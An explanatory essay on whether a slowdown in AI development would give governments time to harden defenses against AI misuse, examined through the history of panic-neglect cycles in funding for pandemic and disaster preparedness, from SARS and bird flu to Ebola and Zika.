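# Panic and neglect in preparedness funding, and whether an AI slowdown would be used to build defenses

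## The panic-neglect cycle and the case for slowing AI

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, from one company holding back a release to a limit agreed on by several governments. In 2026 people in the industry began to use "pacing" for a slowdown in which development continues at a rate meant to let safety work keep up. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also raised a question about extra time that year. A common argument for a slowdown is that society needs time to build defenses against people who would use AI to do great harm, above all with engineered diseases and cyberattacks. Past epidemics and computer breaches offer evidence about whether anyone would use the time that way, because governments and companies had warning, money and years of calm after several of them.

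The argument for slowing AI is that more capable models give attackers more power, while defenses take time to build. Someone who could not have designed a virus or broken into a water utility may manage it with a good enough model. Slowing AI would delay the day attackers get such a model, so defenses would be further along by then. This assumes that defenders will use the added time. Delay makes it possible for a hospital to replace its old software or for a health ministry to stockpile masks, but they still have to do the work and find the money. If they don't, attackers will meet the same defenses at a later date.

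Hardening means making society harder to harm, for example by fixing software, watching for new diseases or stocking protective equipment. A slowdown could also give engineers time to make AI models themselves safer, for example by checking whether a model pursues goals its makers did not intend before training a more capable one. That work happens mostly inside AI companies and a few research institutes, whose staff are already in place and can continue without a vote in a legislature. Hardening falls on health agencies, hospitals, utilities and the people who maintain software, most of whom have no part in a decision to slow AI. A slowdown might therefore make models much safer without hardening society at all. Someone who favors a slowdown purely for model safety could accept everything that follows about neglected budgets and still favor it.

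### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes the period in which hardening could happen. She argues against the idea that the only answer to misuse is to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. The price of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once a model has reached a given level of ability, the price of matching it falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few largest clusters, but to stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox, it would have to police a fixed level of ability. As that level became cheaper to reach, the government would have to watch more and more people, with less and less effect.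 Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

The adaptation buffer is the interval between the first appearance of a dangerous capability in frontier models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do but cannot do yet. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching critical infrastructure operators what is coming, helping them rework their practices, and getting new AI capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, she lists screening synthetic DNA orders, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and that these are sketches. Much of the list has nothing to do with AI, and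 public health officials have been asking for some of it for decades.

In her account, a modest delay in a capability's spread and better forecasting both lengthen the buffer. Companies already create such delays when they keep a new model private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. Managed access, in which a company gives a capable model to selected users such as software defenders before or instead of the public, has the same effect. Anthropic released Claude Mythos this way in 2026. Better forecasting lets people start work on a danger earlier. She judged that the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of this.

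If the leading AI companies stop advancing, capabilities that nobody has yet will arrive later. This gives defenders more time before the buffer opens, though they have only forecasts to work from during that time. A slowdown does not lengthen the buffer for capabilities that the leading models already have unless it also applies to the followers, because the cost of copying those capabilities keeps falling while the leaders wait.

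Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be enough. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or a new technique might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. She also leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She writes that using the buffer well would take "multiple ambitious, large-scale projects with a real sense of urgency". Whether anyone would start such projects and keep paying for them depends on attention and budgets, and most of the evidence on this comes from outside AI.

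### The panic-neglect cycle

The panic-neglect cycle is a burst of spending and attention after a disaster that fades before anyone has built lasting protection. The expression comes from global health. In January 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, World Bank president Jim Yong Kim called the world "dangerously unprepared" for future pandemics (World Bank, *Kim outlines vision for private, public sectors to work together*, 2015). He later told an audience at the Skoll World Forum in Oxford that what happens every time is "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". According to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*, he added that international support for the bank's new pandemic financing facility had collapsed to two donors.

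Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) credits the phrase "cycles of panic and neglect" to Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Sands had earlier chaired the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which produced *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). The opinions in that report were the group's own, although people often call it a World Bank report. The bank established the group, acted as its secretariat and announced its findings in *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017). The report, as quoted by Think Global Health, describes the pattern as throwing money at a serious outbreak and then "neglecting to fund preparedness when the news headlines move on".

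In his preface to the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness report, Sands explains why the pattern is hard to break: "the mark of success is that nothing happens". He also insists that preparedness is an ongoing requirement, which in budget terms calls for base funding, the regular yearly budget that pays for staff and upkeep between emergencies. An outbreak usually leads to an emergency appropriation instead, one-off money that a legislature votes outside the regular budget. A laboratory network that starts on an emergency appropriation will lose its technicians unless it gets base funding within a few years.

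Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, writing in Think Global Health, estimated that all international aid for pandemic preparedness from 1990 to 2021 totaled $6.5 billion. That was less than 1% of health aid over a period that included SARS, swine flu, Ebola and the first two years of COVID-19.

Two political scientists, Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca, described a similar pattern in 2016 as a "fear-apathy cycle" and looked for its cause in how people judge risk. Ashley Fox, a public administration scholar who applied their idea to COVID-19 early in the pandemic, points to two habits of mind. People judge an event likely if they can easily recall examples, and they tend to swing between ignoring a remote danger and treating it as certain. Past success can therefore mislead people. Health workers contained SARS and MERS with great effort, but the lesson people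 remembered was that frightening new viruses fizzle out.

### Why neglect follows

The general theory predates the phrase. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public interest in most domestic "crises" in America regularly rises and then gives way to boredom, and that this pattern has little to do with changes in real conditions. He was writing soon after the first Earth Day, when concern about the environment was still climbing (Gupta 2015). His issue-attention cycle has five stages: (1) the problem exists but few people notice it; (2) the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it; (3) the public learns what real progress would cost; (4) interest gradually declines; and (5) other issues take its place, in what Downs called the "post-problem" stage. Downs relied on his own observation and offered no measurements, so his account alone is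 more a plausible hypothesis than a finding.

Others have since measured parts of the cycle. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) studied what voters reward by matching presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, for nearly every US county, with federal disaster spending and estimates of damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly sixteen to one, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year. Michael Bechtel's figures for 1985 to 2010, which appear in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), show an even wider gap, with 97% of spending going to relief and 3% to preparedness.

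The model that Healy and Malhotra fitted has this basic form:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error

The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, and the year effect controls for national swings. The regression therefore tests whether the president's party did better in a county when that county got more money than usual. Spending enters as ln(dollars per person + 1), so each additional dollar counts for less. In the version that also includes preparedness money from the previous term, the coefficient on relief is 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore adds 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the vote of the president's party. The paper's estimate is roughly $27,000 of relief per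 extra vote. Preparedness spending has no detectable effect, with a coefficient of −0.136 and a standard error of 0.104.

Voters were passing up spending that prevented more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra also compared damage with earlier preparedness spending and estimated that one dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a presidential term, and about $15 over its lifetime after discounting future savings and allowing for wear. Later writers often repeat the $15 figure without its uncertainty. The standard error on the underlying coefficient gives a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 within a term, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might return less.

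One of their less-noticed results is that relief spending rose by 0.072% where damage rose by 1%, but preparedness spending did not respond significantly to damage. In these counties, the money that followed a disaster mostly went to repair. Panic after a disaster can therefore lead to heavy spending without adding protection, which leaves little to neglect later. Preparedness spending did rise after the September 11 attacks. Grants to fire departments, most of them connected with terrorism, raised federal preparedness spending from $0.53 to $3.55 per person in the run-up to the 2004 election.

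*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. Its large national surveys found that most Americans want more spending on prevention even when it means higher taxes or less relief, and that they favor hypothetical candidates who offer it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures. The survey samples were not random draws from the population, and people may find it easier to back prevention in a questionnaire than in a tight budget year. But the two studies measured different things, election returns in one and opinions in the other, and both can be right if voters never hear about prevention work such as strengthening a levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about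 relief than about prevention. If so, neglect is partly a mistake by officials. Publicity might correct it, but officials who make that mistake still have no reason to spend on prevention.

When Healy and Malhotra split disaster relief into money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and money for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, only the direct payments won votes. This is probably because people reward what they personally receive. Impatience does not seem to explain it, since spending in the last year before an election worked about the same way as spending over three years. Preparedness consists almost entirely of public goods, which protect people whether or not they paid for them. A country with a good disease laboratory catches outbreaks that would otherwise have reached its neighbors, and a programmer who repairs a widely used piece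 of free software protects companies that have never heard of her. Whoever pays gets a small part of the benefit, and so has good reason to wait for someone else to pay. Fear may override this incentive for a while after a disaster, but does not remove it.

Forgetting can leave people unprepared even when they would benefit directly from preparing. Flood insurance shows this because a household that buys a policy gets the payout itself. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, Justin Gallagher (2013) tracked the number of US flood insurance policies before and after large regional floods. The figures he presented for LSE (2014) cover 10,841 communities between 1990 and 2007. The federal program always offers the insurance and, as the American Economic Association (2016) points out, hardly changes the price after a flood, so a jump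 in sales reflects a change in how people see the risk. Sales spike in the year after a flood, then fall steadily to their earlier level within nine years.

The flood risk need not have changed over those nine years. Gallagher tested which kind of learning fits the pattern, and the data fit better with people who update sensibly on what they know but forget older floods or never learned of them. Someone who remembered the full record of local floods would have no reason to sharply raise their estimate of the risk after one more flood and then sharply lower it. Communities that had not flooded, but shared a television market with ones that had, also bought more insurance, at one-third the rate. News coverage is a likely route for this effect. The result suggests that a salient crisis, a harmful event vivid enough to move public attention and budgets, can lead people it never touched to protect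 themselves.

Pandemic and cyber defense are underfunded both because they are public goods and because people forget the danger. An AI slowdown would solve neither problem. If it prevented new dangers, years would pass without much happening, and people let their flood insurance lapse during quiet years like these.

### Cycles, ratchets and a test in five links

After a crisis, spending can rise and stay near the new level (a ratchet) instead of giving way to neglect. Downs allowed for this, observing that institutions created at the height of concern almost always persist, and that problems that have been through the cycle keep getting more attention than problems nobody has discovered yet.

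*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested that by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorting them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. In the areas where the data reach far enough on both sides, including defense, welfare and transportation, activity after the peak decade was on average 66% higher than before it. Peters and Hogwood called the cycle asymmetric because activity falls after the peak but stays above its earlier level. Their result makes it likely that agencies created in a crisis outlast it. But reorganizations recorded in a government manual don't show how much those agencies can do, since an office can survive for decades with too few people to do its job.

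Whether funding appears to follow a panic-neglect cycle can also depend on how it is measured. Brookings tracked donor funding for "global functions", health work such as vaccine research and pandemic preparedness that benefits many countries at once. The share of donor health funding that went to this work rose from 23% in 2013 to 29% in 2015, after Ebola struck, then fell to 24% in 2017, which looks like a typical panic-neglect cycle. But the dollar amount rose from $5.9 billion to $7.3 billion and then fell only to $7.0 billion, so most of the increase remained. The share fell mainly because total health funding had grown. The category is broad, though, and pandemic funding within it may have fallen faster than the total, since Brookings found that donors did not sustain that funding.

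Nor is falling spending always neglect. A warehouse costs more to build than to run. To tell a cycle from a ratchet one has to follow a crisis through to what people can actually use years later, along a chain of five links:

1. Attention: the event moves the public and the people who set budgets.
2. Money voted: a legislature, donor or company board promises funds for protection, as distinct from relief.
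3. Money spent: the funds reach the people who do the work.
4. Capacity built: there is now a laboratory, a stockpile, a trained team or a repaired system that was not there before.
5. Capacity maintained: it still works several years on, usually because base funding has replaced the emergency appropriation.

A break at any point leaves the public about as exposed as before, and totals announced in the first months don't show whether the later links will hold. Sands worried about the second link when he warned, in the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness report, that countries would lose heart if they drew up detailed plans and no money followed. The fourth link is the hardest to judge from outside, because a country can pass an inspection and still cope badly. Think Global Health describes cross-country research in which traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care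 capacity, were not meaningfully connected to how countries fared against COVID-19, but trust in government was.

Policymakers can cut funding for a protection even after it has demonstrably worked. Malaria came back 75 times across 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, and Brookings attributes most of those resurgences to policymakers withdrawing funding once the disease seemed to be under control.

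## SARS and the influenza scares, 2003 to 2013

In late 2002 a coronavirus passed from animals to people in southern China. It caused severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia that killed about one patient in ten. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert in March 2003. Health workers isolated patients and traced their contacts, which stopped the outbreak by July without a vaccine or proven drug. WHO counted about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths, most of them in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Toronto. The United States had eight laboratory-confirmed cases and no deaths.

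The next coronavirus to spread worldwide appeared at the end of 2019, about sixteen years after SARS had shown governments what such a virus could do. That is more time than most proposals for slowing AI would provide. Brookings lists SARS among the outbreaks after which donors turned their attention elsewhere, but its figures start in 2013, too late to confirm this. US federal grants are a better record because they began before SARS and continued for years after it.

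### Grants that began with anthrax

In the fall of 2001, within weeks of September 11, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. A federal grant program for state health preparedness had existed since 1999, but it grew substantially after the attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service. A second program, for hospitals, was created in response to them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had $294 million for biodefense in 2001 and $2.9 billion in 2002, according to *HHS Biodefense Funding*, a White House chart. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began to offer round-the-clock service. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of such laboratories, calls this a "brief surge".

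The country was therefore already spending heavily when SARS arrived, and it used some of its new defenses against the disease. According to the Congressional Research Service, states had begun to update their quarantine laws after 2001, and the new powers helped some of them manage SARS.

The budgets did not jump a second time after SARS. State grants fell in fiscal 2004, which began in October 2003 and was the first full budget that Congress could write with SARS in mind.

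| Fiscal year | State health preparedness grants ($ million) | Same, in 2013 dollars | Regular appropriation for state and local preparedness ($ million) | Hospital preparedness grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,000 (includes 2001) | 1,295 | 940 | – |
| 2003 | 970 | 1,228 | 1,039 | 515 |
| 2004 | 850 | 1,048 | 918 | 515 |
| 2005 | 863 | 1,029 | 919 | – |
| 2006 | 1,091 | 1,261 | 823 | – |
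| 2007 | 897 | 1,008 | 767 | – |
| 2008 | 729 | 789 | 746 | – |
| 2009 | 689 | 748 | 747 | – |
| 2010 | 698 | 746 | – | – |
| 2011 | 614 | 636 | – | 352 |
| 2012 | 619 | 628 | – | 352 |
| 2013 | 585 | 585 | – | 332 |

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, runs the state grants. The grant totals come from CDC's *2015 National Snapshot of Public Health Preparedness* (2015), include supplements for smallpox and pandemic flu, and are adjusted to 2013 dollars using the consumer price index. The regular appropriations, from CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*, exclude the emergency flu money but include a smallpox supplement in 2003, which explains part of the drop the next year. For hospitals, the 2003 figure comes from Trust for America's Health (2021), a nonprofit that tracks these budgets, and the 2004 figure comes from Homeland Security Today.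 The last three hospital figures are award totals from CDC (2011), Infection Control Today's *HHS grants bolster healthcare and public health disaster preparedness* and CDC's *HHS grants to bolster disaster preparedness for health care, public health* (2013).

From 2003 to 2013, state grants fell by 40%, or 52% after inflation, and hospital grants fell by 36%, or 49% after inflation. Some decline was reasonable once laboratories had bought their equipment. But a cut of about half after inflation is hard to explain that way, because the state grants also pay the yearly salaries of epidemiologists, laboratory staff and field investigators, as Trust for America's Health points out.

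CDC's total preparedness budget fell by 13%, from $1.75 billion in 2002 to $1.51 billion in 2009, while the part for states fell by 21%. Over most of that period, money was moving into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical supplies, whose budget rose from $298 million in 2003 to $570 million in 2009. CDC's *2013-2014 National Snapshot of Public Health Preparedness* reports a much larger fall, with the agency's preparedness funding $1 billion lower in 2013 than in 2002. That is hard to reconcile with CDC's own total for 2002 and the roughly $1.4 billion that Congress gave it for preparedness in 2014.

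Federal grants can also rise without total spending rising by as much. In December 2003, five months after SARS ended, Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not?* (2003) examined what almost $2 billion in federal money had bought. According to *Who's prepared?*, an account of the findings in the trade magazine ISHN, 32 states had cut their own public health spending while the federal money arrived. Only Florida and Illinois were fully ready to hand out medicine from the national stockpile, and only 13 states had a plan for a flu pandemic. States were short of revenue after the 2001 recession and might have cut anyway, so the federal grants may have prevented deeper cuts. Either way, some of the new federal money only made up for state cuts. The same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when states reduced public health spending by nearly $392 million in a single year, according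 to Trust for America's Health.

CDC found, however, that health departments got faster at several tasks between 2011 and 2012, as funding was shrinking. The share of *E. coli* results that laboratories analyzed and entered in a national database within four working days rose from 90% to 94%, and emergency managers reported for duty nine minutes sooner on average. In two drills in 2013, 83% and then 94% of grant recipients met a 45-minute deadline for making contact. CDC was grading its own program, and these tasks are small. Still, state health departments in 2013 could do things they could not do in 2001, with far less money than at the peak. In terms of the five-link chain, some of the capacity remained after the funding fell. No drill measured whether it could cope with thousands of patients at once.

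### Bird flu: a large vote without a pandemic

The one clear rise in the table, in 2006, came from fear of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997 and then spread across Asia. By November 2005 it had infected more than 120 people and killed more than 60 (Lister 2005, *Pandemic Influenza*). It did not pass easily between people and never caused a pandemic. Other events had also caused alarm. In October 2004 a production failure at a single plant cut the US supply of injectable seasonal flu vaccine in half, and in August 2005 Hurricane Katrina showed how badly the government could handle a disaster.

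The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) records what the administration requested for pandemic flu and what Congress approved. The first requests were small and were not a response to SARS. The administration asked for $100 million for vaccine supply in February 2003, a month before WHO's global SARS alert, and Congress approved $50 million. In November 2005 the administration asked for $7.1 billion, most of it for HHS to use over three years. Congress approved $3.8 billion in December and $2.3 billion the following June, about 85% of the request in under eight months.

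Congress never approved the third installment, $1.16 billion for 2008. Other attempts to fund the work also failed. For 2007, HHS asked for $352 million in its regular budget, and Congress specified $100 million. Two emergency bills that year would have added $625 million. President Bush vetoed the first, and Congress removed the flu money from the second after the administration objected that its regular budget request for 2008 already covered the need. In November 2007, Bush vetoed the HHS budget for 2008, which included $764 million for pandemic flu.

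HHS appropriations for pandemic flu fell from $5.7 billion in fiscal 2006 to $100 million in 2007. Part of the drop was a matter of timing, because the administration had planned to use the $2.3 billion that Congress voted in mid-2006 during 2007. No one involved argued that the danger had passed. The first veto was mainly about the war in Iraq, and the second was about total domestic spending. The administration was even trying to move the work into base funding, as critics of emergency appropriations recommend. But once the flu money depended on ordinary budget politics, unrelated disputes could delay it.

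Tracing what agencies actually spent is harder, partly because new vaccine factories serve seasonal flu as well as pandemics and agencies report their budgets inconsistently, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the results are clear, though. HHS put $10 million into a year-round supply of eggs, in which manufacturers grow flu vaccine, and Congress voted another $10 million for sewers so that the only domestic plant for injectable vaccine could expand. Federal money later helped build a factory in Holly Springs, North Carolina, that grows flu vaccine in cells instead of eggs. It opened in 2009 and was still making vaccine in the 2020s. The government also bought antiviral drugs, and when a flu pandemic arrived in 2009, CDC released about 11 million courses, according to Khan (2016). Spending prompted by a scare without a disaster had therefore bought protection that was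 ready three years later. A factory with paying customers every winter also had a better chance of lasting than a grant program.

### The 2009 pandemic and the masks

The 2009 flu virus, H1N1, came from pigs and caused a milder pandemic than people had feared from H5N1, though CDC later estimated that it killed about 12,500 Americans in its first year. The Obama administration asked for $1.5 billion that April and raised its request in June. Congress then approved $7.7 billion, with $1.9 billion available immediately and the rest available if the president showed a need for it. Much of the money was spent on vaccine, but most of the doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, and tens of millions expired unused.

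About $1.4 billion for H1N1 went to state and local health departments through a grant that CDC's *Funding and Guidance for State and Local Health Departments* lists separately from the regular one. All 62 states, cities and territories that received the regular grant also received this one. Because the H1N1 grant was separate, the table doesn't show a surge in funding during the pandemic. State grants were $689 million in 2009 and $698 million in 2010, then fell to $614 million in 2011. A health department could have been hiring temporary staff with the H1N1 grant while losing permanent staff funded by the regular one.

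Other programs ended altogether. Since 1996, the Metropolitan Medical Response program had supported 127 local areas where hospitals, police, fire and ambulance services planned together for a mass attack. According to *Healthcare Preparedness*, it has had no federal funding since 2011. That December, Trust for America's Health's *Issue Category* (2011) warned that cuts also endangered 51 of the 72 cities in another federal readiness program.

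The national stockpile shipped about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 pandemic, most of what it held. These close-fitting masks filter out at least 95% of fine airborne particles, and health workers need large numbers of them in any outbreak of a respiratory disease. The government never came close to replacing the ones it shipped, and in early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million still in date.

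Falling budgets explain only a little of the failure to replace the stockpile's 85 million N95 masks. Congress gave the stockpile $570 million in 2009 and, by CDC's figures, $549 million in 2014, a drop of about 13% after inflation. N95s cost less than a dollar each at the time, so replacing all 85 million would have taken at most 15% of one year's budget. The managers spent most of their money on drugs and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and similar threats. Only governments buy smallpox vaccine, whereas mask factories sell to hospitals every day, so managers could hope to buy more masks when they needed them. They could not rely on doing so if every country wanted masks in the same month. The stockpile's total budget stayed fairly steady, so it did not reveal the shortage of masks.

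### SARS vaccines without SARS

In 2004 a Chinese company and the US National Institutes of Health each started a small safety trial of a SARS vaccine. Neither vaccine went much further. The disease had disappeared by then, so no one could test whether a vaccine prevented it, and companies had no market in which to recover the cost of development. Researchers were also cautious because some early candidates seemed to worsen lung damage in animals that later caught the virus.

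A group in Houston under Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi kept working longer than most. With a government grant they designed a candidate vaccine meant to avoid this problem, and by 2016 they had manufactured a batch for human trials. They could not find anyone to pay for the trials, and the batch stayed in a freezer. Hotez told a House committee in March 2020 that a tested SARS vaccine might have offered some protection against the new virus or at least given researchers a head start. The protection is uncertain, since the two viruses differ and nobody had tried the vaccine in people. The head start is easier to believe, because a safety trial would have shown years earlier whether vaccines of this type were safe and what dose to give.

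In those years, government scientists and their university partners continued to study the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, especially after MERS, a related disease, appeared in 2012. By 2017 they had worked out how to hold the protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and several COVID-19 vaccines later used their method. Ordinary research budgets covered this work, so its yearly funding did not depend on an outbreak. The Houston vaccine, by contrast, needed a single large payment for a product with no current use, after fear of SARS had faded.

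### Where the outbreaks struck

SARS barely affected the United States, so US budgets are weak evidence of how countries respond to their own disasters. The places that suffered most built new institutions. Taiwan, where the authorities had sealed a Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside, set up a National Health Command Center in 2004 so that one office could direct hospitals, borders and supplies in an epidemic. That same year, Hong Kong, where 299 people died, opened its Centre for Health Protection, and Canada, where 44 died, created the Public Health Agency of Canada.

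All three still existed in 2020. Taiwan activated its epidemic command on January 20, before it had found a case, and soon rationed masks and directed factories to make more. Hong Kong's center traced contacts from the first weeks. Canada's agency had failed to maintain some of its emergency supplies. In 2019 it closed a warehouse in Regina and threw away about two million N95 masks, which it had bought in 2009 and which had expired around 2014, and it did not replace them. Ontario, the province that SARS had hit, bought some 55 million N95s after the outbreak, but in 2017 its auditor general found that more than 80% of the province's emergency supplies had expired. Canada fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that activity stays higher after a crisis well, but it also fits the reservation that an office can outlast its ability to do its job.

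Direct experience clearly helps to get institutions started, but it does much less to explain which protections last. Hospital staff in Toronto died of SARS, yet the masks still expired. The anthrax attacks and H1N1 both killed Americans at home, but the state grants shrank and the masks there were not replaced. Mainland China had the most SARS cases and responded with a national online system for reporting unusual infections, but local officials in Wuhan were slow to use it in December 2019.

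The kind of protection seems to matter more. An agency has staff, a building and a line in the yearly budget, and abolishing it takes a decision that someone has to defend. N95 masks last about five years, so a stockpile expires unless someone keeps deciding to replace it. Frequent use also helps. Taiwan activated its epidemic command center for H1N1 in 2009 and for H7N9 bird flu in 2013, which gave its officials practice and reminded the government why it was paying for them. Taiwan also had an unusual reason to look after itself, because it is not a member of WHO and could not count on prompt information from abroad. There are too few places to compare to separate these causes with much confidence. Taiwan may also be a biased example, since its command center became famous because 2020 went well there.

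South Korea had only a few suspected SARS cases in 2003 and no deaths, but it created a disease control agency in 2004. The agency was not ready when a single traveler brought MERS into the country in 2015. The disease spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals. After the outbreak, it gave the agency's head a higher rank, hired more outbreak investigators, widened their legal powers to trace contacts and allowed emergency approval of new diagnostic tests. In February 2020 it used emergency approval to clear a coronavirus test within weeks of the country's first case. But these reforms were less than five years old and had not yet been through a quiet period as long as the one in which Ontario let its masks expire.

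## Ebola in West Africa and the years before COVID-19, 2014 to 2019

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. People catch the virus from the body fluids of the sick and the dead. No earlier outbreak had reached 500 cases, but this one spread through the cities of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. Doctors in the United States diagnosed only four cases. But one of those patients, a man who had flown from Liberia to Dallas, infected two of his nurses, and Ebola dominated American news in the weeks before the November elections.

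President Obama asked Congress for $6.18 billion on November 5, the day after the midterm elections, and on December 16 he signed a law that provided $5.41 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2015 Funding to Counter Ebola and the Islamic State (IS)* lists the amounts requested and approved. Congress gave 16% more than Obama had requested for immediate needs, but nothing for a $1.54 billion contingency fund that agencies could have used if another disease suddenly appeared.

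About $3.7 billion of the total was for work abroad, $1.1 billion for the domestic response and $515 million for research, according to *The U.S. Response to Ebola* by KFF, a health policy nonprofit. Most of the foreign money paid for the emergency, including treatment units, protective clothing and safe burials. The part meant to outlast the epidemic was $597 million for CDC to help other countries build laboratories, disease surveillance and national health institutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* shows how much of each part agencies had not yet obligated, or committed to a contract, grant or other expense, about a year later.

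| Purpose | Voted ($ million) | Not yet obligated ($ million) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid abroad | 1,436 | 533 | 37% |
| CDC work against Ebola abroad | 603 | 369 | 61% |
| CDC global health security | 597 | 525 | 88% |
| CDC grants to US states | 255 | 56 | 22% |
| US hospital preparedness | 209 | 21 | 10% |
| Late-stage vaccine and drug development | 157 | 4 | 2% |
| Other domestic preparedness and response at HHS | 352 | 347 | 99% |

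The balance for disaster aid dates from June 30, 2016, and the others from January 1. The balance in the last row probably reflects panic. Congress had more than tripled the administration's request for that part of HHS, and a wave of American patients never came. The large balance for global health security was more deliberate, because CDC had until September 2019 to use the money and had planned the work over five years.

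### Zika and the unspent money

That unspent money became an argument against approving more when Zika spread through the Americas. Mosquitoes carry the virus, and infection in pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. WHO declared an international emergency on February 1, 2016, and three weeks later Obama asked Congress for $1.89 billion. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Harold Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, had already told the White House that about $2.7 billion of the Ebola money was unused and should go to Zika first. More than 50 health organizations urged Congress to approve new money instead of taking it from Ebola and global health security, according to AAMC's *White House Requests $1.9 Billion Emergency Zika Funding*.

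In April the administration stopped waiting and redirected $589 million from existing budgets, $510 million of it from Ebola funds. The House and Senate passed separate bills in May, for $622 million and $1.1 billion. Republicans accused Obama of padding his request, and Democrats accused Republicans of stalling (PBS, *3 months later, Congress ready to act on Obama's call*). A compromise bill then failed in the Senate three times. Democrats objected to terms that could have kept some of the money from Planned Parenthood clinics, and to cuts to funding under Obama's health care law. By July, mosquitoes in Miami were infecting people. In August HHS took another $81 million from its own budgets, including accounts at its agencies for mental health and for children and families.

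Obama signed a $1.1 billion Zika law on September 29, 220 days after his request, compared with 41 days for the Ebola money. The contingency fund that Congress refused in 2014 would have been larger than the Zika appropriation, though agencies might have spent it on Ebola by then. According to KFF's *The Status of Funding for Zika*, the administration had wanted most of the Zika money to remain available until agencies spent it, but Congress set a deadline of September 2017. A health department that used the money to hire mosquito-control staff could promise them about a year of work.

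Congress could act quickly in an emergency but did not do so reliably. The delay also showed that when emergency money is meant to last several years, an agency that spends it carefully appears to have more than it needs. The transfers seem to have done little harm to the global health security program. Most of the Ebola money the administration moved came from economic aid, and CDC eventually obligated $596 million of its $597 million.

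### The 2018 funding cliff

This $597 million paid for a program that predated the epidemic, the Global Health Security Agenda, a joint effort to help countries detect and contain outbreaks. The United States and other countries launched it in February 2014, a month before Guinea's report. International rules already required countries to have these abilities by 2012, but only about 20% reported that year that they did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA)*. Congress appropriated no money to CDC for the work until Ebola arrived. Officials already had a plan when the money came, which may be one reason the results were better than those of many crisis programs.

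According to *Global Health Security* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, CDC and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had obligated more than $1.2 billion from the 2015 to 2019 budgets by March 2020 and paid out about $1 billion, in at least 34 countries. US officials judged that 14 of the 17 countries receiving the most intensive help had developed or demonstrated capacity in most of 11 areas, such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency operations. Most of the capacities had held steady or improved since 2016 and 2017. The officials were assessing their own program, and they also reported that many countries lacked staff, money and strong institutions. Animal health had made less progress than human health. GAO photographed a damaged outer door and exposed wiring at one veterinary laboratory in Ethiopia.

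Uganda's emergency operations center is one of the clearer successes. According to CDC, health facilities reported suspected cases of deadly fevers to the center immediately, and it quickly sent responders to collect samples. When a family carried Ebola into Uganda from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in June 2019, the virus did not spread further inside the country. But Uganda had stopped several Ebola outbreaks before the Agenda existed, so American money accounts for only part of this success.

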